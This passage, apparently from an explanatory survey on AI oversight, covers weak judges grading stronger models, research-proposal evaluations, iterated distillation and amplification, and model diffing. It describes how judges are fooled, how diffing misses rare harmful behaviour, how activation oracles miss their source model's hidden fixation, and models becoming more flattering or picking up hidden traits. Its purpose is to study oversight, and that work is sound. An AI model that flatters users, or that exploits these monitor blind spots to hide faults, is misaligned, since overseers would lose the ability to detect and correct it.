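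The judge in each of these combinations was at least as capable as the model it was training. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less. With only 12 combinations, the researchers couldn't determine whether the judge's ability or its lead over the other model mattered more.

A weak model might do better at criticizing a stronger model's work than at grading it, because a critic can point out one bad step without being able to solve or grade the whole problem. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model writes criticism but doesn't grade, and the strong model's performance on reasoning and alignment tests improved over successive rounds of training.

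### Judging research proposals

Work is hardest to judge when it has no answer key or quick test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined one such task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the comparisons where the researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

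The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time. Each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points because there were so few pairs of proposals, and almost all the models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree with the labels 77% of the time.

The labels are the researchers' opinions, so a low score shows disagreement with them but doesn't prove bad judgment. One reader of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that the models also had too few resources to form a considered opinion.

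Models do much better when experiments can answer the question. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems with measurable scores and let them design a series of experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing time as the best human expert to reach the same score. A weaker model that judges research may therefore be more useful if it can ask for an experiment than if it only reads the proposal.

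### Iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, proposed building a better overseer out of weaker parts. His scheme, *iterated distillation and amplification*, repeats two steps:

1. **Amplification.** A person receives a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into easier ones. Copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results.
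2. **Distillation.** Developers train a new model to give the combined answer directly, without the splitting.

The new model then replaces the old one in the first step, so the person can take on harder questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes using the answers to easier subquestions as the training signal for a hard one.

In each round, the person and the copies together are the reference system, and the new model is the replacement. This avoids the usual problem with a weaker reference, because the combined overseer is meant to be more capable than any model developers have trained so far. A new model that agrees with it would therefore improve on those earlier models. But the overseer might need hours for each answer, so developers can compare the new model with it on only a small share of possible questions.

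Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea in 2018 on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A program stood in for the person and split up the questions. The model learned to solve the problems without anyone giving it the final answers. These problems split neatly into parts, though, and it is less clear how a person would split a question such as whether an argument is convincing.

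The main objection is that distillation may not preserve the overseer's good behaviour. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2018 that training might not produce a system that imitates a person and does nothing else. Distilled students often fail to match their teachers, and through subliminal learning they can pick up traits that their training examples don't mention. In this scheme, any fault in the new model carries over to the next overseer.

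Small errors can grow quickly. Suppose every question splits into ten parts, and one wrong part makes the whole answer wrong. If the model errs on 1% of parts, the overseer errs on 9.6% of questions. Even if distillation copies the overseer perfectly, the next overseer errs on 63% of questions.

Christiano replies that developers can add safeguards to both steps. During amplification, the overseer can ask several copies the same question and take a majority vote. If their errors are independent, three copies reduce the error rate on each part from 1% to 0.03%, and the overseer errs on only 0.3% of questions. That leaves room for distillation to add some errors without the total growing from round to round. During distillation, the overseer can search for inputs on which the new model behaves badly and inspect the model's internal workings. Christiano also argues that the new model doesn't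 have to match the overseer exactly. If it keeps the overseer's willingness to accept correction, people can fix its other faults later.

The measurements of correlated errors weaken the first part of this reply. Copies of one model have the same weights and are likely to make the same mistakes. If all the copies share half of their errors, 0.5% of parts remain wrong no matter how many copies vote, and the overseer gets about 5% of questions wrong. The argument about correction is stronger because it requires distillation to preserve much less. But distillation must still preserve one trait through every round, and developers would have to confirm that it does on a small sample of the questions the model will face.

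### Comparing a new model with its predecessor

*Model diffing* looks for systematic differences between two models. Developers use the old model as a reference because they know how it behaves, and a list of changes takes less time to examine than a whole new model. They don't have to assume that the old model was right. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) adds that ordinary tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to test, while diffing can reveal changes nobody expected.

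One approach compares the models' written replies. Developers give both models the same prompts, ask a third language model to describe how the replies differ, and check each description on new prompts. For example, one description might be that the new model flatters users more. If developers find flattery in 120 of the new model's 1,000 replies to the new prompts and in 40 of the old model's 1,000, the difference is much too large to be chance. The new prompts are essential. If developers tested 200 descriptions at the usual 5% threshold, about ten would pass even if none were true.

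Another approach uses *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature might respond to legal language or to apologies. Developers look for features that are much more common with one model than with the other. A *crosscoder* is a related network that learns a single set of features from both models' activations, so developers can look for features that only one model has. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* extends this to models with different designs, which matters because a replacement often has a new design.

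Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved version of a simple method based on language models performed about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders and usually described broader differences in behaviour. The simpler method also works when developers have access only to a model's replies.

Internal methods can also show differences that don't exist. Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that the usual way of training a crosscoder can make a feature shared by both models look unique to the new one.

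Like any comparison with an older system, diffing misses faults that the two models share. Comparing replies also misses rare behaviour. If a new model does something harmful on one prompt in 100,000, developers who try 10,000 random prompts have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Methods that examine the models' internals might reveal the feature responsible, but only if some of the prompts activate it.

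A more capable model also differs from its predecessor in many harmless ways. Its answers may be longer and its programs better organized, and someone has to pick out the few changes that matter. If a language model does this, it may overlook a change it doesn't understand.

An inspecting tool built from the new model may also miss the change that developers are looking for. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer questions about a model's activations. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) summarizes work by Fornasiere and colleagues, who gave one model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, then built an oracle from each. Each oracle tended to miss the fixation of the model it came from but caught the other one. The same pattern appeared in 20 models that each had a secret word.
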